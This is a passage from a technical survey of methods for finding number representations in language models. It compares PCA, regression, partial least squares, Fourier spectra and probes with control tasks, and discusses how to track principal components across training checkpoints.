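The ordinals were already mostly in the correct order in the earlier of each model's two versions, and longer training didn't obviously improve the order. This order had therefore formed by the earlier checkpoint, but two late checkpoints can't show when.

*Gemma 3 270M's Digit Embeddings* is a more informal observation. The embeddings were a natural place to look because they hold 170 million of the model's 270 million parameters. The post applies PCA to the ten digit vectors and plots three components, in which the digits from 1 to 9 form the rough circle described earlier. It doesn't report the explained variance, so it is impossible to tell whether the circle accounts for most of the differences among the digits or for little more than the minimum. The first three of the nine possible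 components hold at least a third of the variance even if the digits are unrelated. Rotating a three-dimensional plot until a pattern appears is also more likely to turn up a chance pattern than inspecting a single component.

### Faint number lines and regression

A model can have a number line even when the first principal component isn't one. In each row of the table, the representations of the digits 0 to 9 contain the same number line, with consecutive digits one unit apart, plus other variation in perpendicular directions. The correlations are absolute values.

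| Added to the number line | First component: variance | Correlation with value | Second component: variance | Correlation with value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A private part of length 3 for each digit | 56% | 1.00 | 6% | 0 |
| A gap of 10 between odd and even digits | 76% | 0.25 | 24% | 0.97 |
| A sideways shift of 15 for "0" alone | 82% | 0.69 | 18% | 0.73 |

In the second row, the first component captures the odd/even gap and the second captures the number line. In the third, a single unusual vector, the one for zero, splits the line between two components. Repeating the analysis without zero would recover it. A real model's number vectors may differ in dozens of stronger ways, and a faint number line could then appear anywhere in the ranking or be split among many components.

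The same problem arises in regression on principal components, where analysts often keep the components with the most variance and drop the rest. *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) uses four examples to show that low-variance components can matter as much for prediction as high-variance ones.

Regression avoids the problem by using the numbers' values. It fits a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w\cdot x_i+b$ is as close as possible to the value $y_i$ of each number, even if the vectors vary little along $w$. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) uses this approach, but its probe predicts $\log_2 y$ from a hidden state instead of $y$, for numerical stability.

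Partial least squares (PLS) lies between PCA and ordinary regression. PCA maximises the variance of the scores and ordinary regression maximises their correlation with value. PLS maximises their covariance with value, which is large only if the scores both vary a lot and follow the values. Its first direction has a simple formula,

$$w\propto\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)\,\tilde x_i ,$$

which adds up the vectors of above-average numbers and subtracts those of below-average ones, with the most extreme numbers counting most.

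Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, chose PLS over PCA for this reason. They asked Llama 2 13B for numerical facts, such as the year in which a person was born, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the person's name. Seven PLS components of the hidden states for 1,000 people predicted the year in the model's answer with an $R^2$ of 0.91, meaning that they accounted for 91% of the variance in the years. Regression on principal components found no comparably small set of predictive directions. PLS also found none when the researchers shuffled the years or replaced the hidden states with random vectors, so its flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. The hidden states were for names rather than number tokens, but the geometrical problem is the same.

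In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) compared PCA and PLS on numbers themselves. They gave six models short prompts that assign numbers, including a number $x$, to letters. They recorded the hidden state at the final equals sign, where the model was about to repeat $x$. The numbers came from groups around successive powers of ten. For each model, they reported the layer in which the first component explained the most variance.

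In five of the six models, the first component had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with value and explained between 31 and 60 per cent of the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, it explained 48 per cent, the second-highest share, but its rank correlation was only 0.41. PLS reached 0.93 on the same model, although in a different layer. The first component can therefore explain much of the variance without ordering the numbers by value, and a model may still have a number direction when this happens.

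The controls weaken the positive results. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with random letter strings that matched the tokenised numbers in length. The strings had no numerical value of their own, so the researchers read each one as a number in base 26. In Pythia-2.8B, the first principal component ordered the letter strings almost as well as the numbers (0.89 against 0.94), though it explained half as much variance. With PLS, the letter strings in Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.93, the same as the numbers. Length alone can therefore produce much of the apparent order when a set spans several powers of ten.

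Regression also distorts spacing. AlQuabeh and colleagues measured how the gaps between groups grew from one power of ten to the next. A growth factor of 10 means the number line is evenly spaced, and a factor of 1 means it is logarithmic. In Mistral-7B, the factor was 1.05 with PCA but about 15 with PLS. They attribute such differences to the regression target, since a method fitted to evenly spaced values will favour directions along which the numbers look evenly spaced. PCA does not use the values, so when it finds an ordered component, the spacing along that component is a better guide to compression.

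A linear probe can fit a compressed number line well over a narrow range, because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight there. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* similarly treats the logarithmic geometry found with PCA as compatible with the success of linear probes.

PCA can miss numerical structure in token embeddings that a probe can detect. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Golkar and colleagues, who projected standard number embeddings with PCA and found that successive integers were not in order. The 2026 paper takes this as evidence that the embedding layer represents numbers as separate entries rather than points on a continuous line. But the projection only rules out order on the plotted components. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* reports almost perfect decoding of values from embeddings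 in several open models, using a probe designed for the embeddings' wave-like structure, and concludes that earlier work had strongly underestimated these embeddings.

### Commercial embedding models

The widest reported gap between regression and PCA comes from models that produce embeddings for search. Here, an embedding is a single vector for a whole text, so a number such as 0.3728 gets one vector however many tokens it contains. In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem and colleagues (2025) tested seven such models from Google, OpenAI and Voyage AI. They sampled up to 500 numbers at a time from positive decimals between 0 and 1, decimals between −1 and 1, and positive and negative integers, varying the number of digits up to 20.

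For each sample, they measured how well a linear model recovers the values, how well the first principal component alone does so, and what share of the variance that component explains. They argue all three figures should be close to 1, because the numbers themselves vary in only one dimension. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the seven models and all digit counts.

| Numbers | $R^2$ of linear model | $R^2$ of first component | Variance in first component |
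|---|---|---|---|
| Positive decimals | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.02 to 0.97 | 3 to 36% |
| Decimals of both signs | 0.85 to 1.00 | 0.01 to 0.82 | 3 to 55% |
| Integers of both signs | 0.48 to 1.00 | −0.03 to 0.87 | 2 to 44% |

Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) presented a two-page version at the AAAI conference under the same title. It covers one leading model per company, and the first component held between 2 and 44 per cent of the variance in these models. The figure in its summary is less than 40 per cent, which doesn't match its table. In the longer paper, a smaller Voyage model reached 55 per cent. Recovery of the values was near-perfect for positive decimals, but for long integers of both signs the $R^2$ of Google's model fell to 0.48.

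Davies and colleagues conclude that the models add substantial noise to numbers and don't represent them as continuous. The gap between the two methods is real, but it supports only a weaker conclusion.

The linear fit is weaker evidence of numerical order than it looks. For a decimal drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the first decimal digit determines the value to within a tenth, and predicting the value from that digit alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.99. A vector from which the first digit can be read would therefore give an almost perfect linear fit, even if it represented the ten digits in no particular order. The study does not include a comparison with an untrained model, which might pass the same test just by representing different digits differently.

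The first component's $R^2$ has a similar weakness when the numbers have both signs. In plots of the integers from −1,000 to 1,000, the first component in the three leading models separates negative from positive numbers but contains almost no information about their size. For values spread evenly on both sides of zero, sign alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.75. With decimals of both signs, six of the seven models scored between 0.69 and 0.80 at every precision, about what one would expect if the component encoded little besides sign.

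The explained variance is low partly because the sample contains many different numbers. The eleven numbers from 0 to 1 with one decimal place give at most ten components, so the first must explain at least 10 per cent of the variance. Five hundred different numbers with many decimal places give up to 499 components, which lowers that minimum to 0.2 per cent. Davies and colleagues found that explained variance drops steeply as the precision of positive decimals increases, but some of that drop would occur regardless of how the models handled the extra digits.

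No direction can account for more variance than the first principal component, so if that component accounts for 2 per cent, a number line accounts for at most 2 per cent. The remaining variance need not be noise. Suppose a number line has a variance of 1, and ten perpendicular directions unrelated to value each have a variance of 2. The number line then accounts for about 5 per cent of the total variance and the first component for about 10 per cent, but a linear fit still recovers every value exactly.

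Those other directions may be part of how a model represents numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the hidden states of numbers in GPT-J as a combination of a line and several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Davies and colleagues count such periodic structure as noise because it isn't value, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark present evidence that GPT-J uses it to add numbers. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) gives another example, from transformers trained to predict the output of random-number generators. In one model, the first four components of the token embeddings held only about 15 per cent of the variance, yet they followed simple properties of the numbers' binary digits. The third, for instance, followed how the number of ones in even positions compared with the number in odd positions. The paper attributes the remaining variance to the many directions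 the model needs to keep its tokens distinct.

A first component that explains little of the variance doesn't show that a representation is discontinuous. If the points move smoothly around a circle as the numbers increase, the variance is split equally between two components, and neither puts the numbers in order. A smooth curve that bends through more dimensions spreads the variance over more components. A test for continuity would have to check whether numbers close in value have vectors close together at every scale, which explained variance doesn't measure.

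## Finding periodic structure with Fourier spectra and probes

A Fourier transform suits periodic structure better than principal component analysis, which splits a circle between two components. The transform measures how much of the variation among number vectors repeats at each possible period. A strong period of 10 suggests that a model represents last digits, but it doesn't guarantee that a classifier could read the last digit from a vector. Researchers test that with probes, and the two methods can give different results.

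### The Fourier spectrum

Let $e(n)$ be the embedding of the number $n$, for $n$ from 0 to $N-1$. The discrete Fourier transform along the number index is

$$F_k=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}e(n)\,\exp\left(-\frac{2\pi i\,kn}{N}\right),\qquad k=0,\dots,N-1 .$$

Each $F_k$ is a vector with one complex entry per embedding dimension. It captures the part of the embeddings that completes $k$ cycles over the $N$ numbers, so its frequency is $k/N$ and its period is $N/k$. The power at that frequency, $\lVert F_k\rVert^2$, sums the contributions of all dimensions. A Fourier spike at period $T$ is a peak in power at frequency $1/T$ relative to neighbouring frequencies. Fu and colleagues divide every power by the median, which puts different models on one scale. Centring the embeddings changes only $F_0$, which contains the average embedding.

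Chance patterns are a smaller problem with Fourier spectra than with principal components. Random vectors have about the same power at every frequency. With 1,000 of them in 1,024 dimensions, the power typically varies by about 3 per cent, so the step-0 model has an almost flat spectrum. A frequency with twice the usual power is then very unlikely to arise by chance. This is true only if the variance is spread over many dimensions. If one oversized coordinate dominates, the highest of 500 frequencies can easily have six times the average power by chance.

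An evenly spaced number line over 1,000 numbers has most of its power at the longest periods, and the power falls smoothly as the periods get shorter, without a spike at 10. The ten digits in the running example are too few to distinguish such a line from a cycle of period 10. They allow only five periods (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2), and an evenly spaced line from 0 to 9 has 63 per cent of its power at period 10 because no longer period is available. Fourier analysis therefore needs a long run of consecutive numbers, preferably one whose length is a multiple of the periods of interest.

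Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) first reported such spikes in language models, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They took the Fourier transform of GPT-2-XL's embeddings of the integers from 0 to 520 and found outlying components with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Other pre-trained models had similar spectra. Any pattern that depends only on the last digit is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2, so the four spikes may well belong to a single structure. A single circle of period 10 would produce only the spike at 10.

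Zhou and colleagues also trained the same architecture from random weights on addition problems alone. The resulting model got 94.4 per cent of the test sums right, and its number embeddings had no such spikes. They concluded that the spikes come from pre-training on text.

### Probing for the remainder

A linear probe for $n \bmod T$, the remainder of $n$ after division by $T$, is a logistic regression with $T$ classes. It learns a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each remainder $c$, then assigns a number to the class with the highest score $w_c\cdot e(n)+b_c$. Its accuracy is hard to compare across periods, because guessing gets half the answers right for $T=2$ but only a tenth for $T=10$. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With classes of equal size,

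$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}.$$

A kappa of 85.4% at $T=10$ corresponds to an accuracy of $0.1+0.9\times0.854$, or 86.9%. The same accuracy at $T=2$ would give a kappa of 73.7%.

Fu and colleagues ran this probe on the token embeddings of eight pre-trained models. The table gives kappa as a percentage for four of them.

| Model | $T=2$ | $T=3$ | $T=5$ | $T=7$ | $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
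| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | 99.7 | −7.1 | 99.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

A number's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 depend only on its last digit, and probes can read them almost perfectly from all eight models. The remainders for 3 and 7 depend on every digit. Probes for these remainders perform at chance on GPT-2, and of the eight models, only DeepSeek-V3 has a high kappa for 7.

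A negative kappa means that the probe does worse than guessing. For Llama-3-8B at $T=7$, the probe is right about 5.5 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent for guessing. A probable reason is that the numbers with the most similar vectors, such as neighbours and numbers with the same last digit, mostly have different remainders after division by 7, so a probe that generalises from similar vectors makes systematic errors.

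### Held-out numbers and control tasks

These figures are meaningful only if the probe was tested on numbers it wasn't trained on. With more dimensions (1,024) than numbers (1,000), a probe can almost always fit any labels perfectly, even shuffled ones, just as some direction puts ten random digit vectors in order. Fu and colleagues therefore used ten-fold cross-validation, training the probe on nine tenths of the numbers, testing it on the remaining tenth, and rotating until every number had been tested. They repeated this with three random seeds and averaged the 30 results.

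When probing hidden states, one has to split the training and test data by number rather than by sentence. If 437 appears in both the training and the test sentences, the probe can learn to recognise 437 and recall its label without learning a general rule about last digits.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this kind of memorisation. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the tags only by recognising individual words. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

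A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence that it found something the linear probe missed. Shrinking the hidden layer raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help.

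For numbers, the equivalent control assigns each number a random last digit, which stays the same in every sentence where the number appears. This control is informative only if the same numbers occur in the training and test data because, as Hewitt and Liang note, a probe can beat chance on it only for words seen in training. When whole numbers are held out, as they always are for token embeddings with one vector per number, the probe can only score at chance on the control.

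Shuffled labels can still reveal an error in the procedure, such as test numbers leaking into the training data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten shuffles across three model seeds. On a two-way task, the average control accuracies were between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent.

Control tasks also matter when comparing vectors from different stages of training. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network that received the same word vectors. Probes on the two had almost equal accuracies, at 96.6 and 96.3 per cent, but the control accuracy was 65.2 per cent for the trained layer and 75.7 per cent for the untrained network. The probe on the trained layer therefore had less opportunity to succeed by recognising words, so the similar accuracies do not mean that training added nothing.

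This difference does not always go in the same direction. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found much lower control accuracy on a randomly initialised model than on a trained one, and argues that this accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Anyone comparing checkpoints therefore has to run the control at each one.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same control tag. This objection is weaker for numbers, since the last digit of 437 is always 7.

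### Why a spike doesn't guarantee separable classes

A spike and a successful probe might seem to be two signs of the same structure. Fu and colleagues proved that power at period $T$ is necessary for linearly separable classes but not sufficient. Their proof compares two kinds of variation. Let $C_r$ be the class of numbers with remainder $r$, $\mu_r$ the average embedding of that class, and $\mu$ the average of all the embeddings. Between-class scatter measures how far the class averages lie from the overall average, and within-class scatter measures how far the numbers lie from their own class average:

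$$\operatorname{tr}S_B=\frac1T\sum_{r}\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2,\qquad \operatorname{tr}S_W=\frac1N\sum_{r}\sum_{n\in C_r}\lVert e(n)-\mu_r\rVert^2 .$$

The matrices $S_B$ and $S_W$ record the scatter in every direction, and their traces give the totals. Averaging over a class cancels every wave that does not repeat after $T$ numbers. The class averages therefore keep only the power at the frequencies $1/T, 2/T,\dots,(T-1)/T$. If $\Phi_T$ is the total power at these frequencies and $T$ divides $N$, then

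$$\operatorname{tr}S_B=\frac{\Phi_T}{N}.$$

If $\Phi_T$ is zero, all the class averages are equal. A linear classifier can't perfectly separate classes with the same average, so perfect separation requires some power at these frequencies. This is a weak condition, because even random vectors have some power at every frequency.

The theorem is worded more strongly, as a guarantee that no linear probe can beat chance when $\Phi_T$ is zero. This is true of a fully fitted logistic regression, whose best weights are then zero, but not of every linear classifier. For example, if three even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2 and three odd numbers at 1, 1 and −2, both averages are 0, but a classifier that labels negative values even and positive values odd gets four of the six right.

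To show that power is not sufficient, Fu and colleagues constructed embeddings with a single dimension:

$$e(n)=A\,(n\bmod T)+B\left\lfloor \frac nT\right\rfloor .$$

With $T=5$ and $N=25$, the numbers form five blocks of five. $A$ is the spacing between neighbours within a block, and $B$ is the shift from one block to the next. In the table, $A=1$.

| | $B=0.1$ | $B=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of 0 to 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
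| Positions of 5 to 9 | 0.1, 1.1, 2.1, 3.1, 4.1 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| Power $\Phi_5$ | 50 | 50 |
| Between-class scatter | 2 | 2 |
| Within-class scatter | 0.02 | 200 |
| Best linear accuracy | 100% | 36% |

With $B=0.1$, the numbers 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 lie between 0 and 0.4, and the next class starts at 1, so four cuts separate the five classes. With $B=10$, the remainders 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 repeat five times along the line. A linear classifier can divide a line into at most five intervals, one per class. Each run of five numbers that falls within one interval includes only one correct answer, and each of the four cuts can add at most one more. The classifier therefore gets at most $5+4=9$ of the 25 numbers right, or 36 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. For $T=10$ and $N=1{,}000$, the same argument gives a limit of 10.9 per cent.

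Both columns have the same power at period 5, but with $B=10$ there is no visible spike there because the large steps between blocks give the two neighbouring frequencies about three and six times as much power. The theorem thus concerns the amount of power at a period, not whether it exceeds the power at nearby frequencies.

When a representation is noisy, its spectrum can have a visible spike even though the classes are not separable. Suppose a coordinate is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3. Over 1,000 numbers, the expected power is about 1,009 at period 2 and 9 at other frequencies, but a threshold at 0 classifies only 63 per cent of the numbers correctly. The spectrum averages out the noise over all the numbers, whereas the probe has to classify each number separately.

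In an embedding with many dimensions, a probe can look for a direction in which the classes differ a lot and the numbers within each class differ little. The best ratio it can achieve is

$$\lambda=\max_v\frac{v^\top S_B\,v}{v^\top S_W\,v},$$

which is 100 for $B=0.1$ and 0.01 for $B=10$. Fourier power alone doesn't determine this ratio, because it adds up all dimensions and so discards the direction in which the periodic signal lies. Fu and colleagues show that the same power allows values of $\lambda$ that differ by a factor of up to $(T-1)\operatorname{cond}(S_W)$. The condition number, $\operatorname{cond}(S_W)$, is the largest within-class variance in any direction divided by the smallest.

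### Spikes and separability in different architectures

The same gap appears in trained models. Fu and colleagues trained several architectures on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, with the Llama-3 tokeniser and 1,024-dimensional embeddings. Among them were Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, which are linear recurrent networks that carry a running summary of the text from token to token, and the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older recurrent design. Most models had about 300 million parameters, and the LSTM had 232 million. The table gives kappa in per cent at $T=10$ for two optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights.

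| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 | 72 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 78 | 70 |
| Mamba-2 | 77 | 80 |
| LSTM | – | near 0 |

All these models had the usual spikes in their spectra. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its ratio $\lambda$ was about a hundred times smaller. The LSTM's within-class scatter had a condition number of 8,569, so the periodic signal could be lost in directions where numbers with the same last digit differ widely. From the spectra alone, one might have concluded that the LSTM represented last digits best.

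The researchers attribute the failure to the LSTM's design rather than its capacity, because a version with 4 layers instead of 12 gave the same result. This is weak evidence, since a smaller model can't show what a larger one would do. Adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, was a better test. This raised kappa to 85 per cent at $T=2$ and 39 per cent at $T=10$, and lowered the condition number to 1,048. The design therefore explains much of the difference, although the improved LSTM remained well below the Transformer at $T=10$.

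Kappa can be low even when the representation contains the information being probed. For the Transformer trained with Muon, kappa was 85.4% at $T=10$ but only 63.5% at $T=5$, which corresponds to accuracies of 86.9% and 70.8%. A number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5, so converting the predicted last digits to remainders would give an accuracy of at least 86.9% at $T=5$. The $T=5$ probe does worse, probably because it has to put pairs of digits such as 3 and 8 in one class. These digits lie opposite each other on a circle of period 10, and no linear boundary can group them without including digits in between.

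Changing the training data can also reduce separability while leaving the spikes in place, as a later section describes.

### Sinusoidal probes

Probes for remainders test one period at a time. Recovering the number itself is a stricter test. Rounding the output of the previous section's linear regression to the nearest integer would require a very precise fit. The values from 0 to 999 have a standard deviation of 289, so a regression with an $R^2$ of 0.999 would still have a typical error of about 9. If the errors followed a normal distribution, rounding would give the correct integer only about 4 per cent of the time. Predicting the logarithm, as in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, makes the errors proportional to the number's size, so large numbers are the hardest to recover exactly.

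*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* attributes the low accuracy of earlier probes to this mismatch between a straight line and wave-like embeddings. Its sinusoidal probe gives each candidate number $n$ a fixed list $s_n$ of sines and cosines of different frequencies, evaluated at $n$. For an embedding $x$, the score of each candidate is

$$\text{score}(n)=(W_{\text{out}}\,s_n)\cdot(W_{\text{in}}\,x),$$

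and the probe picks the highest. Training adjusts only the matrices $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$. An ordinary classifier with 1,000 classes could never name a number absent from its training data, because it would have learned no weights for that class. The sinusoidal probe can, because a formula supplies $s_n$ for every number. The long waves narrow the answer down to a range and the short ones select a number within it.

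The researchers tested this probe on models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families with 20-fold cross-validation, so each test used about 50 numbers that the probe had not seen, with 1,000 possible answers. Its accuracy was nearly perfect in most models and consistently higher than that of the straight-line, logarithmic and binary-digit probes. In the one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Its accuracy was 0 on random vectors and on embeddings shuffled among the numbers, so the probe's flexibility doesn't explain the result.

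The comparison may exaggerate the difference between the probes. The sinusoidal probe compressed each embedding to 100 dimensions and penalised large weights, whereas the straight-line probe used least squares with more dimensions than training numbers, so it could fit its training data exactly. The paper's suggestion that models don't encode numbers linearly also doesn't follow from the result, because the sinusoidal probe is itself linear in the embedding, and an embedding can contain a number line alongside periodic features. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that researchers have described number representations as a helix, a circle for each digit, a line and a set of periodic features. These descriptions overlap, and the choice of probe partly determines which one a study finds.

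Circular probes decode a number digit by digit. Each one projects a hidden state onto a plane and reads one digit from the angle. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), these probes decoded every number in the validation set correctly in the best layer of Mistral 7B. In Llama 3 8B, probes trained on numerals also decoded the words from "zero" to "fifty" with up to 68.6 per cent accuracy, which they could not have done if they had only memorised numeral tokens.

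The learned matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ in the first sinusoidal probe can mix many waves, so the probe's success doesn't prove that each feature of an embedding is a sine wave. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) built a stricter version with one wave per feature, $a_j\sin(\phi_j+f_jn)$, whose amplitude, phase and frequency are learned. They tested both versions on hidden states from every layer of six models, using numbers in recipes, legal dates, medical codes and mathematical problems. The training and test sets contained different numbers.

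Both sinusoidal probes exceeded 80 per cent accuracy in all but two cases and 90 per cent in most, with the weakest results mainly in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on natural text also worked on artificial sums, but probes trained on sums did not transfer well to natural text. Štefánik and colleagues therefore warn against drawing general conclusions from artificial prompts.

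OLMo 2 32B is an exception: its token embeddings have a less regular spectrum, and the sinusoidal probe decodes numbers from them poorly. Yet *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* reports that the model gets only 0.05 per cent of additions and 0.37 per cent of subtractions wrong. The model can evidently tell numbers apart, so the probe's failure shows only that the model's embeddings don't fit the sinusoids the probe assumes. Štefánik and colleagues excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters, so they did not test whether their stricter probe works better on this one.

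## Following one structure across checkpoints

The methods described so far measure structure at a single checkpoint. Finding out when a structure arises requires measuring it at many checkpoints, but it is not obvious how to match principal components between them. PCA computes its components separately at each checkpoint, so the first component at step 2,000 may not correspond to the first component at step 1,000, even if the embeddings have barely changed.

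### Why separately fitted components don't line up

Components fitted separately at each checkpoint have arbitrary signs and can also swap rank. Suppose a number line accounts for 14 per cent of the variance among the digits and a gap between odd and even digits accounts for 13.5 per cent. If the gap widens slightly, it takes over the number line's rank. In a plot that tracks the component at that rank, the correlation with numerical value then collapses, although the number line is intact.

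Components of nearly equal variance also mix. If two components have variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and training adds a covariance $c$ between their scores, PCA returns a new pair rotated by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2c}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}.$$

With variances of 2 and 1, a covariance of 0.05 rotates the pair by 3 degrees. With variances of 1.05 and 1, the same covariance rotates it by 32 degrees, and each new component mixes the number line with the odd/even gap. The Davis–Kahan theorem extends this to any number of components. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) explains that the theorem's bound on the rotation is proportional to the size of the change and inversely proportional to the gap between the variances. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) proves a version that needs a gap in only one of the two matrices compared,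 so we only need to check the gap at a reference checkpoint.

Climate scientists use North's rule of thumb to decide whether a gap is wide enough. Under this rule, the sampling error of a component's variance $\lambda$ is about $\lambda\sqrt{2/N}$ for $N$ independent samples, and components whose variances differ by less than that are probably mixtures. Counting the 768 coordinates of an embedding as samples gives an error of about 5 per cent of $\lambda$, or 0.7 percentage points for a component with 14 per cent of the variance. The two components in the example above therefore fail the test. This version of the rule is lenient because the coordinates of a trained embedding are not independent. At step 0 almost every component fails, because the nine components of ten random vectors each have between about 9 and 13 per cent of the variance, so neighbouring ones are only about half a point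 apart.

Shields, DeSantis and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, show how common these faults are. They applied PCA to maps of air pressure from climate models, each run many times from slightly different starting conditions, much as one might train a language model with several seeds. In a reconstruction of the historical record, two patterns over the southern Pacific differ by only about one percentage point in the variance they explain. The share of each model's runs in which these patterns swapped rank ranged from 0 to 93 per cent across 17 models, although the researchers warn that such rates depend heavily on sampling.

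They also refitted the components of North Atlantic pressure in overlapping 100-year windows of three simulations. The first component was fairly stable, with at least 88 per cent of the correlations between windows above 0.8. For the third component, only 30 to 44 per cent were above 0.8. A faint number line may well lie among the later components, so it could be similarly hard to track.

### Matching components and comparing subspaces

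One remedy is to refit at every checkpoint and then match each component to the closest component at a reference checkpoint, flipping its sign if necessary. Within one training run, the cosine between two components' directions is a good measure of closeness, because unrelated directions in 768 dimensions have cosines of around 0.04. Correlating the ten digits' scores is much less reliable, because each checkpoint has nine components and the best of nine unrelated matches typically correlates at about 0.6.

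Shields and colleagues found that automatic matching resolved most swaps, but different measures of similarity sometimes gave different matches, so someone had to inspect the maps. Matching also can't undo mixing, because neither of two blended components has a counterpart at the other checkpoint. Picking whichever component best follows the numbers' values at each checkpoint is no substitute for matching, because each pick is a new search that could succeed by chance.

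Comparing whole subspaces solves the problem of mixing. Let the columns of $V$ be the first few components at one checkpoint and those of $\hat V$ the same number at another. The principal angles between the two subspaces are

$$\theta_i=\arccos\sigma_i,$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $V^\top\hat V$. If the second and third components swap, mix or change sign, but still span the same plane, both angles are zero. *Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2017) proves that the resulting distance depends only on the subspaces and not on the vectors chosen to describe them. The subspace should end at a wide gap in variance, since otherwise a component may swap in or out of it.

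*PolyPythias* uses such angles to track probes for seven properties of language, such as part of speech and sentiment. The angle between the probes of consecutive checkpoints rose until about step 1,000, stayed high until about step 10,000 and then fell to around 20 degrees. It roughly followed the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and did not track the probes' accuracy directly. Principal angles measure how far a representation has moved. They don't show whether a plane contains a number line, because one can form without the plane moving.

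A third approach fits one set of directions to several checkpoints together. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does this with crosscoders, networks that learn a single set of features from the hidden states of two or three checkpoints. Each feature either belongs to one checkpoint or is shared, so features don't have to be matched across checkpoints afterwards. The fit gets worse and more features never activate as the checkpoints get further apart in training.

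### An axis fixed at the final checkpoint

It is simpler to fit one axis at the final checkpoint and project the vectors from every earlier checkpoint onto it. Climate scientists do something similar when they project simulations onto patterns from a reference dataset. Shields and colleagues consider this well suited to simulations of the historical climate, but not to past or future climates in which the patterns change. Training also changes a language model's patterns a great deal, so an axis fitted at the final checkpoint may not suit earlier ones.

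In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) fitted a sparse autoencoder to the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to 25 checkpoints. The autoencoder, a neural network, described each hidden state by one of 512 learned features. The researchers labelled these features by subject and counted how many were active on exam questions at each checkpoint. Fewer than 3 per cent were active during the first 1,000 steps, and over 99 per cent were active at the final step. But a feature that already existed along a different direction would have counted as inactive, so the curve partly measures how closely each checkpoint resembles the final one. Some mathematics features were active from the first steps. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that this reflects how common numerical and formal text is, but chance alignment with the fixed features is a more likely explanation, because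 the model has learned almost nothing by then.

A fixed axis can also put numbers in order before any learning has taken place. Suppose the final vector of digit $i$ still contains some of its random starting vector $x_i^{0}$, plus a learned part $l_i$:

$$x_i=a\,x_i^{0}+l_i .$$

Take as the axis the value-weighted sum of the final vectors, which is the first direction of partial least squares: $w=\sum_i c_i x_i$ with $c_i=y_i-4.5$. Projecting the step-0 vector of digit $j$ onto it gives

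$$x_j^{0}\cdot w=a\,c_j\lVert x_j^{0}\rVert^2+a\sum_{i\ne j}c_i\,x_i^{0}\cdot x_j^{0}+\sum_i c_i\,l_i\cdot x_j^{0}.$$

The first term increases linearly with the digit's value because $w$ contains a copy of every digit's starting vector, weighted by that digit's value, and each starting vector lines up with its own copy. The other terms are mostly noise, since unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular.

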